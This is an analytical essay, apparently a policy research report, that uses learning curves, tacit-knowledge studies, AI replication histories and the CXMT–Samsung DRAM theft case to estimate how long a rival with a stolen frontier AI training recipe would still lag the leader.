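A code base is also more complete than an article. A circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire, but a training program will not run until every setting has a value, including settings that nobody knows are important. The details missing from a training recipe are those the code doesn't specify, such as cooling, cabling and the exact behaviour of a storage system. Storage behaviour caused the slow data loading on Upstage's cluster.

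Collins later found a much longer delay. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins attributes the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge and also stresses personal contact and trust. Scientists who doubt a result have less reason to keep trying when their own attempt fails. A rival with a stolen recipe has less cause for doubt, because it knows that the leader used the recipe to train a working model.

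Collins (2001) includes nuclear weapons among the fields where researchers have shown the influence of tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the main argument for this in 1995. They wrote that weapons design depends on judgement that designers acquire through long experience and pass on in person. They argued that if a generation of designers retired without successors, the knowledge could disappear even though the documents survived, and nuclear weapons would be in a sense uninvented. Later designers would have to reinvent part of what the documents left out.

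The argument supports a low θ for decisions that nobody can fully check in advance, including some in a frontier training run. It is less useful for estimating the value of θ. A country that copies a bomb must also produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the years it takes include industrial work that has little to do with missing judgement. AI developers also get feedback far more often than bomb designers, because they can measure the loss at every step of a training run.

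### Copying everything at once

Chip-making supports a higher θ, at least when the copy includes the equipment. A chip factory, or fab, follows a written process recipe. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) attribute low yield to a gap between the process specified in the recipe and the way the factory actually runs it. They call closing this gap learning.

The gap exists partly because one group writes the recipe and another uses it. In the drug industry, highly trained staff develop a process in small batches on very precise equipment, and an ordinary workforce then has to run it at volume. Some steps also change with scale, so making 10 kilograms of a substance instead of 10 grams takes more than multiplying every quantity by 1,000.

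Around 1991, Intel responded to such problems with a policy called Copy Exactly. Each new high-volume factory had to use the same equipment as the fab where engineers had developed the process, and nobody could change the recipe until the factory was producing high yields at high volume. Before the policy, yields dropped when a process moved to a new factory with newer machines. Terwiesch and Xu contrast Intel's 1.0-micron process, the last it transferred the old way, with its 0.5-micron process. With Copy Exactly, the new factories continued along the development fab's yield curve, which amounts to a θ near 1.

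The policy has costs. Intel had to buy machines that were already out of date, and most of its competitors knew about Copy Exactly and chose not to adopt it. Terwiesch and Xu's model explains when it pays. The model tracks the quality of the recipe separately from the factory's knowledge of how to run it, and knowledge changes like this:

change in knowledge = (speed of learning × learning effort) − (disruption × change in the recipe)

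Changing the recipe improves it but makes some of what people have learned irrelevant, so freezing it at first can be best even when changes cost nothing to make. Freezing makes most sense when initial knowledge is low, learning is difficult, the product has a short life and demand is rising steeply. A rival with a stolen AI recipe meets at least the first two conditions, and should probably not try to improve the recipe before completing a run.

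In the model, θ also depends partly on the rival's choices. A rival that buys the same chips, network equipment and storage system as the leader keeps most of the experience in the recipe. A rival that has to use different chips, for instance because of export controls, must rewrite low-level code and retune settings, and each change makes some of the leader's experience irrelevant. The value of θ could therefore differ greatly between two rivals that stole the same files.

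Copy Exactly differs from a theft because Intel was moving a process between its own factories, with access to the people who had developed it. Even transfers inside one company can disappoint. Lapré reports that the tire-cord factory successfully ran one production line as a learning laboratory. When the company copied the line's design in other plants, the results fell short of expectations because those plants neglected management support and the mix of expertise needed to solve problems that crossed departments.

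The nearest evidence from AI is a 2025 remark by Alex Paino, who led machine learning for the pre-training of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that Paino thought redoing GPT-4 would probably take only five to ten people. He based this partly on GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's level that OpenAI had trained using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme. Training GPT-4o took far fewer people than training GPT-4 had. Daniel Selsam, a researcher on the team, added that finding out that someone else has done something makes it immensely easier.

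Paino's estimate suggests that tools and code had taken over most of the work of training GPT-4. But the five to ten people would be OpenAI's own staff, with years of experience of large runs, and the estimate covers only staff numbers, not time or computing. It is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's experience was no longer held mainly by a large workforce, but weaker evidence that outsiders could use that experience. It also suggests that only a few people may hold the remaining know-how, so a rival that hired two or three of the right engineers could raise θ considerably.

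GPT-4 was also two years old by then. OpenAI's work at its largest scale seems to have been different. In the extracts from the same discussion in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4, because no single cluster had enough computing power and the job had to span several. A thief who had taken the GPT-4 code would therefore have had a good recipe for GPT-4, but it would have been inadequate for training GPT-4.5.

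The team also described judgements that would be hard to write down. Training looked worrying fairly often, and in about half of those cases it turned out to be fine. One fault was easy to dismiss because it crashed the job only once in every hundred or thousand steps, but the engineers kept looking for the cause. Early in the run, the estimated time to completion was as long as two years, and it fell to a manageable length after they resolved a few problems. A rival could learn from the leader's logs which alarms had been false in that run, but the logs would be less useful for judging a new alarm on a different cluster.

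### A range for three kinds of theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit into a few sentences of ordinary conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. They also find no strong link between an insight's size and its strategic value. Size matters much more for θ than for strategic value, because a short idea can convey a brilliant discovery but hardly any of the experience gained from running a cluster.

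The ranges below are judgements. The shares of savings are guesses informed by the evidence above, and the conversion to θ follows the GAO version of Anderlohr's method. The delays use the eight-run example with an 80% progress ratio, a 10% tolerance and the leader's standard fixed at the date of the theft.

| What the thief takes | Share of the leader's savings preserved | θ | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
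| An idea in a few lines | 0 to 15% | 0 to 0.05 | 33 to 36 |
| Documents, including incident logs | 15 to 55% | 0.05 to 0.25 | 24 to 33 |
| The full code base with its documents | 50 to 85% | 0.2 to 0.6 | 7 to 26 |

If the stolen recipe is only a few lines long, the TEA laser is a fair guide. The idea may still save the rival a lot of research, which θ doesn't include. For documents, θ starts at GAO's weight for methods and reaches the upper end only if the leader records its failures and the reasons for its decisions in detail.

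The range for the full code base is wide because the rival's circumstances matter as much as the files. A value near 0.6 requires the rival to have hardware close to the leader's, a recipe for the scale it is attempting, and staff who have run large jobs before. A value near 0.2 is more likely if the rival has to port the code to different chips. The 0.5 in the eight-run example is therefore somewhat optimistic for the rival. A better central guess would be 0.35, which lengthens the 12-month delay to about 19 months. Values above 0.6 are possible if the rival also hires some of the leader's engineers, but they would then include the engineers' experience as well as what the recipe carries.

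A single θ may also understate how much good records help a rival, because it treats the recipe as a head start on an unchanged learning curve. Miller suggests that a new production line with some experienced workers and supervisors could improve faster than the original line did. In his example, the new line's progress ratio is 44% instead of 80%, though he cautions that the formula can produce unreasonably steep curves. Incident logs could have a similar but milder effect, since a rival that knows which faults the leader met can recognise them sooner.

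Even with the full code base, the rival's first run costs 18 to 68% more than the leader's. If the extra cost is all computing, it equals a lag of about two to six months, using the earlier conversion based on RAND's halving time.

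## Whether the curve holds with few runs and changing hardware

The delays estimated so far rely on a curve borrowed from factories that made aircraft, ships and chips. Applying it to training runs makes sense only if four premises hold:

- Experience causes the improvement. Otherwise a rival that lacks the experience may lack nothing important.
- A handful of units is enough to show a curve.
- The units are alike, so practice on one helps with the next.
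- The rate of improvement per doubling is stable.

Each premise is at least partly false for AI training, but some of the failures lengthen the delay and others shorten it. The eight-run example is the baseline for judging how much each one matters. With an 80% progress ratio, a 10% tolerance and the central guess of 0.35 for the transfer share, it gives a delay of 19 months.

### Experience or the passage of time

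A learning curve can fit the data very well even if nobody learns anything by doing. Suppose unit cost falls at a steady rate μ a year, for whatever reason, while cumulative output grows at a steady rate r. Plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, they give a straight line with the learning exponent

b = μ / r

Sahal showed in 1979 that if price falls exponentially over time while cumulative output grows exponentially, plotting one against the other produces an experience curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this on 51 products and technologies, from transistors to beer. For solar panels, the logarithm of price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318. The ratio of the two, 0.38, matches the exponent they estimated directly. It corresponds to a progress ratio of 77%,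 meaning that price fell to 77% of its previous level each time cumulative output doubled. The same figure would appear whether manufacturers learned by making panels or panels got cheaper every year regardless of output.

Irregular production would help to separate the two explanations, but most of the irregularity is smoothed out in cumulative output. An approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if output grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative output has only about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of annual output.

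They also tested the curve's forecasts by going back to past dates, fitting each curve to six years of data, and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. Even with the actual production figures for the years being forecast, the curves did only slightly better than a plain time trend, which used no production data. The test probably made the curves look more accurate than they are, because most of the data came from published studies of experience curves.

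A time trend that an analyst leaves out makes the learning curve look too steep. If costs would have fallen anyway, the exponent that the analyst finds is

apparent b = true b + (rate of fall without experience) / (growth rate of experience)

Suppose better chips and public software cut a leader's costs by 26% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.3, while its cumulative compute grows fivefold a year, a rate of 1.61. An analyst would estimate a learning exponent of 0.19 and a progress ratio of 88%, even if the leader had learned nothing from its own runs. Causation can also run the other way, because a developer whose training gets cheaper can afford more of it. In 2014, the economist William Nordhaus modelled how these two problems interact. In his data, adding a time trend often changed the estimated effect of experience by a factor of more than ten.

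*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on American military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Battlefield needs, more than prices, determined how much factories made. Production also rose, levelled off and fell, so experience did not increase in step with time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

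They estimated the effect of experience in three datasets, with and without a time trend. The table converts each estimate into a progress ratio and applies that ratio to the baseline.

| Data | Ratio without a time trend | Ratio with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the trend | Delay in months, without and with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 84% | 86% | 33% | 16 and 14 |
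| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 88% | 93% | 54% | 12 and 3 |
| Unit cost, more than 500 products | 93% | 96% | 60% | 1 and 0 |

Experience and time each account for roughly half of the improvement. The evidence is strongest for labour, where both effects are statistically clear. In the contract data, neither effect is significant when the analysis includes both. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that most designs stayed fixed during the war, which limits what we can learn from the results about products that keep changing.

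The M-20 results conflict with those from the bomber plant discussed earlier, where learning seemed to stop once output fell. Mishina rejected cumulative output as a source of savings, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say this conclusion does not generalise to their data. That weakens the case for measuring experience by the largest scale reached.

So experience does appear to cause some improvement, but less than a simple learning curve suggests. A rival may get the rest without stealing or practising anything, if costs fall over time because suppliers sell better machines and engineers everywhere know more. One plant-level study that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, after controlling for the age of the equipment. A rival that can buy the newest chips gets the improvement that comes from newer equipment, but a rival under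 export controls may not.

Research is another possible cause. Lapré describes a study by Sinclair and colleagues of a chemicals manufacturer, in which cumulative output indicated how much of a product the firm would make in future. High expected output made research on that product more worthwhile, and the research cut costs. If a leader's training improves for the same reason, the recipe contains more of the improvement than it would if the improvement came from practice, because people write down research results more fully than what they learn from practice.

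### How much a few units can show

Wright's own series had fewer than 150 and fewer than 40 aircraft, so researchers have always fitted learning curves to small samples, but eight runs is a much smaller sample. How much this matters depends on whether luck affects the cost of only one run, as when a power cut spoils it, or has lasting effects, as when an awkward design choice slows every later run. Lafond and colleagues found that a model in which luck has lasting effects generally fit the technologies they studied better.

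The table shows how precisely an analyst could estimate a true progress ratio of 80% if random variation typically changes cost by 10% from one unit to the next. For comparison, the median in Lafond and colleagues' data is about 7% from year to year. The ranges cover two standard errors on each side.

| Units observed | Range if luck passes | Range if luck sticks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74% to 86% | 69% to 93% |
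| 150 | 79% to 81% | 69% to 92% |

If the effects of luck persist from one unit to the next, observing 150 units is hardly more informative than observing eight. Going from one unit to two doubles experience and adds one unit's worth of luck, while going from 75 to 150 also doubles experience but adds 75 units' worth. Eight runs would therefore be almost as informative as Wright's longer series, but neither would settle the question. The baseline delay is 23 months at a ratio of 69% and 3 months at 93%.

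This calculation also assumes access to comparable costs for all eight runs, which outsiders don't have. A fit to fewer points can easily mislead, as the curve drawn earlier through two of Meta's runs shows.

#### Why early trials teach most

The power curve describes falling costs without explaining them. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) instead models a person making a decision, such as how fast to run a production line. The best speed varies from day to day around a fixed average. The person doesn't know the average and has to choose a speed before seeing the day's conditions. Each trial reveals that day's best speed, which improves the person's estimate of the average.

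Let v be the person's initial uncertainty about the average, measured as a variance, and s the variance of the daily fluctuations. After n trials the remaining uncertainty is

u(n) = 1 / (1/v + n/s)

If the activity needs D separate decisions, and a mistake in any of them reduces the value of all the others, expected efficiency is

A × (1 − u(n) − s)ᴰ

A is the efficiency of a perfect performance. When v equals s, one trial removes half of the initial uncertainty, three trials remove three-quarters, and seven remove seven-eighths. Early trials reduce uncertainty the most because the person knows least at the start.

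Efficiency also levels off at A × (1 − s)ᴰ, because even someone who knows the average perfectly can't predict each day's fluctuation. The ordinary power curve has no such limit. If a leader is already near the limit after eight runs, its later runs add almost nothing, and a rival needs only enough practice to get close to the same limit.

In this model, a stolen recipe lowers v. Jovanovic and Nyarko note that a manual can explain some features of a technology, but people have to work out for themselves the features that depend on their particular workspace, materials and product. Similarly, a rival can copy the leader's code but still has to learn how its own cables and chips behave.

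The gap depends heavily on the number of decisions. Suppose v and s are both 0.2, the leader has done eight trials, and the recipe is worth 2.8 trials to the rival. The rival's costs are then 4% higher than the leader's with one decision, 22% higher with five, and 49% higher with ten. The baseline power curve gives 40%. A frontier run involves far more than ten decisions, but the recipe specifies many of them, and engineers can check others on small models.

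When an activity is complex, later trials can improve performance more than the earliest ones, contrary to the usual rule. With these values, any activity that needs more than seven decisions has an S-shaped learning curve, because fixing one decision helps little while the others are still bad. A rival might therefore improve less from its first run than from its second.

Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to real tasks, including a new operation for widening blocked arteries, for which they had data on about 3,100 operations at 105 centres. A model with a single decision levelled off far too early and explained 31% of the variation in success rates. A model that combined one easy task with another needing 50 decisions explained 96% and matched how surgeons kept improving after hundreds of operations. In a simulated air-traffic control task, 115 students did 18 short trials each, and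 a model with six decisions fitted best. Their estimates of D are rough, however. For a munitions job that people learned in weeks, the estimate was 19 decisions.

The model also predicts that people who start with identical knowledge will diverge because each sees different conditions, and that they will diverge more on complex tasks. They converge again as they all approach the limit. Two rivals with the same recipe could therefore perform quite differently on their first few runs even if they are equally competent.

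#### When costs rise again

The labour needed to build each Lockheed L-1011 fell and then rose again over a longer but irregular series. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard had labour figures for every one. Labour per aircraft reached its low of 226,000 hours at the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, then rose to another peak at the 181st, in March 1980.

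Benkard attributes the rise in labour per aircraft mainly to forgetting. Output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so Lockheed repeatedly laid people off and later trained others. Union rules made this worse by letting senior workers take over junior workers' jobs, so one change in staffing could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard rules out several simpler explanations. A strike in late 1977 affected only a few aircraft, early in the rise. Keeping idle workers on during a slump would have made labour per aircraft peak when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high again.

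The earlier estimates from this airliner were that labour falls 35 to 40% with each doubling of retained experience, and that 4% of experience is lost each month. Both depend on the airliner's volatile history and may be too high for a developer that trains steadily. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed for fading experience in their wartime data, the fit improved only a little.

French nuclear reactors resemble frontier training runs more closely, because they are huge projects and few have been built. Arnulf Grubler found that real construction costs rose as France built more reactors, which amounts to a progress ratio above 100%. One explanation is that France kept moving to new designs. Later work did find learning among reactors built to the same standard design.

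Both findings could be true of AI. A leader that scales up with each model is building a new design each time, so its costs per run may never fall. A rival that repeats a run the leader has already done is building a standard design, so its costs may fall as it gains experience. A ratio estimated from the leader's history could therefore understate how fast the rival learns.

### New versions of the product

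Frontier runs differ in size, network design and chips. Benkard found that even modest differences can limit how much earlier experience helps. The L-1011-500, a later version of the airliner, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. Lockheed built it on the same production line as the others, but only part of the experience from earlier versions carried over. Introducing a new version therefore sets the whole programme back.

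Some variety can help people learn, though. Lapré reports an experiment in which people learned faster from a mix of related tasks than from repeating one task or switching between unrelated ones. In a software services company, more varied work raised productivity in the long term, although learning each new task could lower it at first. A team might therefore learn more from training a series of similar models on similar clusters than from repeating the same run.

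#### Seven generations of memory chips

Memory chips come in clear generations, each holding more data than the last. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, analysed quarterly shipments by firm for seven generations between 1974 and 1992. Within a generation, as much as 90% of a manufacturer's early output could be faulty, but with experience this could fall below 10%. Cost fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience, a progress ratio of 80%.

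Before Irwin and Klenow's study, people usually quoted a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that number through a government report to a magazine article and a Commerce Department study. The department had compared average prices with total industry output from 1964 to 1975, using data from a stockbroker's newsletter. The corresponding 72% ratio would lengthen the baseline delay from 19 months to 22.

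Very little of the learning carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in two of the seven generations and none in the most recent two. This contradicted the industry's view of memory chips as "technology drivers" that lowered the cost of whatever a firm made next. However, in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) found that learning across generations was pervasive for EPROMs, another type of memory chip. Carry-over can therefore differ even between two kinds of chip, and neither result transfers easily to AI.

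Their estimates also bear on the transfer share. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. That is like a θ of about a third, close to the baseline's 0.35, even without any theft. At that rate, a firm with a tenth of world output would get three times as much experience from everyone else's production as from its own.

AI developers probably learn less from one another than chipmakers did, because chipmakers licensed technology to one another and engineers moved between firms. But if some of this sharing happens in AI, the rival would have gained part of the experience that the formula attributes to a stolen recipe anyway, so the theft saved it less time than the formula implies.

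Knowledge spread as well between countries as within them, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, so a rival's nationality may matter less than its contacts and equipment.

Introducing a new process can also disrupt learning on existing ones. Lapré reports that this happened in the semiconductor plants Hatch and Mowery studied, where engineering effort drove early improvements in yield. An AI developer's best engineers can't tune the next cluster and look after the current run at the same time, so a leader's progress may slow whenever it changes hardware.

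#### New generations of AI chips

The reliability records from AI clusters don't show a clear penalty for new chips. The interruption rate fell by almost three-quarters between OPT-175B, which Meta trained on Nvidia's A100, and Llama 3, which it trained on the later H100. Upstage's Solar Open, trained on the still newer B200, had a somewhat higher rate than Llama 3, but the difference could be due to chance. Solar Open had only 17 failures, so its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 9.8 per 10,000 chip-days, a range that includes Llama 3's 4.7.

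Interruption rates differ more within a chip generation than between generations. Meta's RSC-2 cluster and the OPT-175B training run both used A100s, but RSC-2's rate was a sixth of OPT-175B's. Who runs a cluster, how they run it and what they count as a failure seem to matter more than the chip generation. Changing chips also has effects that interruption rates don't measure. A team may have to rewrite low-level code, choose a new numerical precision and learn how the new parts fail.

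A chip change can shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on who has to switch. The table shows how the baseline changes if switching makes half of an organisation's relevant experience useless.

| Who changes chips | Leader's useful experience (runs) | Rival's starting experience (runs) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2.8 | 19 |
| Both | 4 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Only the rival | 8 | 1.4 | 27 |
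| Only the leader | 4 | 2.8 | 1 |

When the leader and the rival both change hardware, the rival is still behind by the same proportion but by fewer runs, so it catches up sooner. If no experience carried over, as in most of the chip generations Irwin and Klenow studied, both would start from zero and the rival's inexperience would cause no delay. The leader's advantage in know-how therefore lasts longest when hardware changes slowly.

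In the last row, the rival would nearly have caught up in skill but fallen further behind in computing power. The leader would have changed chips because the new ones are faster, so it could still train better models than a rival with old chips.

A rival is worst off when it has to change chips and the leader does not. A Chinese developer that steals a recipe written for Nvidia chips and has to use Huawei's would probably be in this position. According to press reports in August 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, could not complete a successful run, and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek was experienced and was using its own recipe, so the difficulty probably came from the chips and their software. A less experienced developer working from stolen code would probably have found it harder still.

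But the penalty shrinks with time. Once one developer has made a chip work for large runs, the supplier can add the fixes to its software for every later customer. Each rival then needs to relearn only what is specific to its cluster. Export controls therefore add most to the delay when a rival is among the first to train at scale on an unfamiliar chip.

### Tools that replace practice

Learning rates also change over time. The NanoGPT contest's curve flattened after the early records, and costs can start to rise again, as they did for the L-1011. In AI training, better tools are the most likely source of change. AI systems now write and debug much of the code at leading developers, and simulation lets engineers find some problems before they have a cluster.

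Some of the 2026 evidence described above suggests that these tools can replace experience with large runs. Meta's rehearsal on ordinary processors, Prime Intellect's AI agents and Argonne's automatic restarts did work that would otherwise have taken practice or an engineer's time.

Other evidence from the same year suggests that some faults appear only on a large cluster. Small tests missed Upstage's storage problem, and Meta's engineers could trace numerical faults to bad servers only by investigating the cluster. An AI system could speed up such a search, but it would still need evidence from the faulty cluster. The agents in the NanoGPT contest could try thousands of ideas because each run was short and cheap, and nobody can do that with runs that last months.

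The effect on the delay depends on who has the tools. Suppose an AI assistant gives both organisations the equivalent of m extra runs of experience. The delay becomes

delay in years = (k × (N + m) − (θN + m)) / r

In the baseline, where k is 0.744, four extra runs for each side cut the delay from 19 months to about 13, and eight cut it to between six and seven. Each extra run removes only about a month and a half, because the leader also improves.

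Better AI assistance could lengthen the rival's delay even though it makes both organisations more capable, because a leader that keeps its best models to itself could get more help than the rival. If the leader's tools are worth four runs and the rival's are worth two, the delay rises to about 25 months. The tools shorten the delay only if the rival's are worth at least 74% as much as the leader's.

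AI assistance may also increase how much know-how a thief can copy. An engineer who diagnoses a fault may write two lines about it in a log, or nothing, but an AI system's stored transcript can include every test it ran and every explanation it rejected. If this raised the transfer share from 0.35 to 0.5, the baseline delay would fall from 19 months to 12. A rival could also use its own AI system to match each new fault against the leader's old ones in the stolen logs, which would make a long and badly organised archive much more useful.

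Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A developer could do so by giving two similar teams the same recipe and an unfamiliar cluster, letting only one of them use AI systems, and comparing how long each takes to reach stable training.

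## Estimated delays compared with observed catch-up times

The formula estimates only the time a rival loses through inexperience. Observed catch-up times also include the months a rival spends deciding to try and the months or years it waits for money, chips and buildings. Splitting each case into time spent deciding, waiting for resources and learning, as far as the dates allow, makes the two easier to compare.

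### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper described the model and its training data but left out the software used to train it. Other developers therefore obtained part of the recipe legally.

Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, and Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3.

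These times mostly reflect how much attention each company gave to large language models. DeepMind had begun scaling up its models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, so its seven-month lag reflects a parallel effort rather than the time needed to copy GPT-3. Google had ample chips and staff but was less interested in large language models at first. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider relying on publication dates would have put its lag at 19 months instead of seven.

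OPT-175B's 23-month catch-up time is the easiest to divide into stages. The project took a core team of 11 an estimated 78 days, and Meta published about four months after training ended, so roughly 16 of the 23 months passed before the project began. The training run needed about 33 days of computing but took about two months because of hardware failures. At 90% effective training time it would have taken 37 days, so slow recovery from the failures added about three weeks.

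Three weeks is too low an estimate for a rival that starts at once, because Meta gained a lot by starting late. In April 2021, engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere published a method for splitting very large models across thousands of chips, and Nvidia released the software, Megatron-LM, which Meta built on. Newer chips also made the final run about seven times cheaper, at an estimated $1.7 million compared with $12 million for GPT-3. A company that started in June 2020 would have had to solve more problems itself and pay more for each attempt.

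EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also set out to replicate GPT-3. Using free computing from a cloud company, it trained a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The group didn't have enough chips to train the full model, so we can learn little from the attempt about whether its members had the skill to do so.

#### Trading experience for money

The GPT-3 replications also suggest roughly how much experience reduces spending on computing. According to a 2022 estimate, a top laboratory that had already trained a very similar model could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 with $2 million of computing, including preliminary work. Four people with a combined two years of full-time experience would have needed $10 million. Only Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI clearly belonged in the first group.

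The less experienced team therefore spends five times as much, whereas the rival in the eight-run example, with a θ of 0.35, starts out spending only 40% more. If the top laboratory had completed eight runs and the small team one, a fivefold difference would imply a progress ratio of 58%, close to the steepest that Dutton and Thomas found in any industry.

Measuring experience in person-years instead gives more plausible results. A fivefold difference in cost corresponds to about 23 times as much experience on a 70% curve and about 150 times as much on an 80% curve. Since the small team has two person-years, the top laboratory would need about 46 person-years on the first curve or 300 on the second. It is easy to believe that a leading laboratory had 46 in 2022, and 300 is possible. Person-years of work on large models may therefore be a better measure of experience than the number of runs,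 at least for comparing a small team with a big one.

However, the two cost estimates are judgements, and their wide ranges overlap ($0.5 million to $5 million and $3 million to $30 million). Part of the difference also comes from the assumption that leading laboratories pay less per unit of computing, rather than from skill.

In the same set of estimates, infrastructure engineers made up about 40% (range 15 to 60%) of the staff on teams that built models like GPT-3. They keep the cluster running, and a written recipe leaves out much of what they know.

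### Newcomers and fast followers

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. The company began training on its Colossus cluster a year later and released Grok-3 in February 2025. It went from no organisation to the largest known training run in 19 months, and for the first 12 it lacked the cluster it needed.

In the eight-run example, a rival with no recipe and no experience needs 36 months to catch up. xAI took much less time, but it had hired experienced engineers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers, and had trained two earlier generations of Grok. The case is therefore evidence against treating a new organisation as inexperienced, and it shows how much of the gap a company can close by hiring.

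DeepSeek is a harder test of the formula because it had little to copy. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, in January 2025. It took four months, whereas the earlier table gives a delay of 33 to 36 months for a rival that takes only an idea described in a few lines.

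Part of the reason is that DeepSeek already had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, and the team that had trained it. Refining an existing model also takes far less computing than a full training run, so a developer can make many more attempts in a year. OpenAI has said it saw signs that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer can gain some of what the leader achieved this way without learning the recipe.

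Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese developers had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Gaps for individual models ranged from 4 to 14 months. Distillation, published research and openly released models shorten this lag, and export controls on chips lengthen it.

The lag can still put a limit on the formula's inputs. If all seven months came from inexperience, the rival in the eight-run example must have started with the equivalent of about 4.8 runs, because it needs 5.95 and adds 1.17 in seven months. That is 60% of the leader's experience, without any theft. A 14-month lag would give 45% and a 4-month lag 66%. If part of the lag came from a shortage of chips, the rival must have started with more experience.

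The rival in the baseline starts with 35% of the leader's experience, all of it from the stolen recipe. An established follower already has most of what it needs from its own runs and from public sources, so a stolen recipe could save it at most the remaining seven months of practice, though it might also save research on techniques that nobody outside the leader has yet found.

### A stolen memory-chip recipe

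None of those companies is known to have used a stolen recipe. The best-documented recent theft of a complete recipe was in the memory-chip industry. South Korean prosecutors say that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, used a stolen Samsung process to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Samsung was the first to develop this generation of the process, which the industry calls 18-nanometre or, more loosely, 10-nanometre-class.

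According to prosecutors cited by Yang for Reuters in December 2025, a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied hundreds of process steps by hand, including equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise yield. They say CXMT then adjusted the process to its own equipment and reached production in 2023. They say it also obtained technology from another Korean chipmaker, SK Hynix, through a supplier. All three companies declined to comment to Reuters.

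The notes contained the kind of detail that the articles on the TEA laser left out. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* lists gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and settings for the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. According to the article, Samsung's own development took five years and cost 1.6 trillion won.

#### Seven years with the recipe, five without

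The researcher copied the process in September 2016, so CXMT took between six and just over seven years to reach production. That is longer than Samsung took to develop the process, but the two periods don't cover the same work, so the comparison doesn't show that the theft saved no time.

CXMT was a new company building its first factory. According to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*, a local Chinese government invested 2.6 trillion won to found it in May 2016, and it immediately began recruiting from Samsung. Samsung had been making DRAM since the 1980s and already had factories, suppliers and trained workers.

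CXMT's own plan was much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* relays a Korean report on leaked court documents, in which prosecutors describe a plan called Project Hefei. The plan was to get the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish research and development in July 2017, and make 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by August 2018. Even with a former head of Samsung's DRAM development leading the project, the plan allowed 23 months to go from recipe to production.

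How late CXMT was depends on which product counts. 김 (2026), in *메모리 1군 진입” 자신감… 5세대 D램 양산 공식화한 CXMT [밀착취재]* reports that the company announced mass production of its first DRAM, an 8-gigabit chip, in 2019. That was about a year behind its plan. By the prosecutors' milestone of 2023, it was 4 to 5.5 years behind. The observed delay after the theft is therefore about three years or about seven. The choice between them works like a tolerance, because CXMT could sell the 2019 chip, but it was not yet the product the company had set out to copy.

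#### What the engineers couldn't remember

The trials produced rare evidence about how a document and experienced people work together. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports the testimony of Jeon, a former Samsung manager who worked on equipment investment at CXMT. Jeon said that CXMT's first 18-nanometre recipe was poor, although the company already employed engineers from Samsung. Tom's Hardware reports that this first attempt, in August 2016, drew on what the engineers collectively remembered.

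Investigators found that a process engineer named Park had copied the process onto 12 notebook pages before leaving Samsung. Once Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

So experienced people did not make up for a missing document. In AI, this suggests that a rival who hired a few of the leader's engineers would gain less than their experience implies if the engineers left all the settings behind. But Park brought both the notes and personal experience of the process, so the improvement doesn't measure the value of the notes alone.

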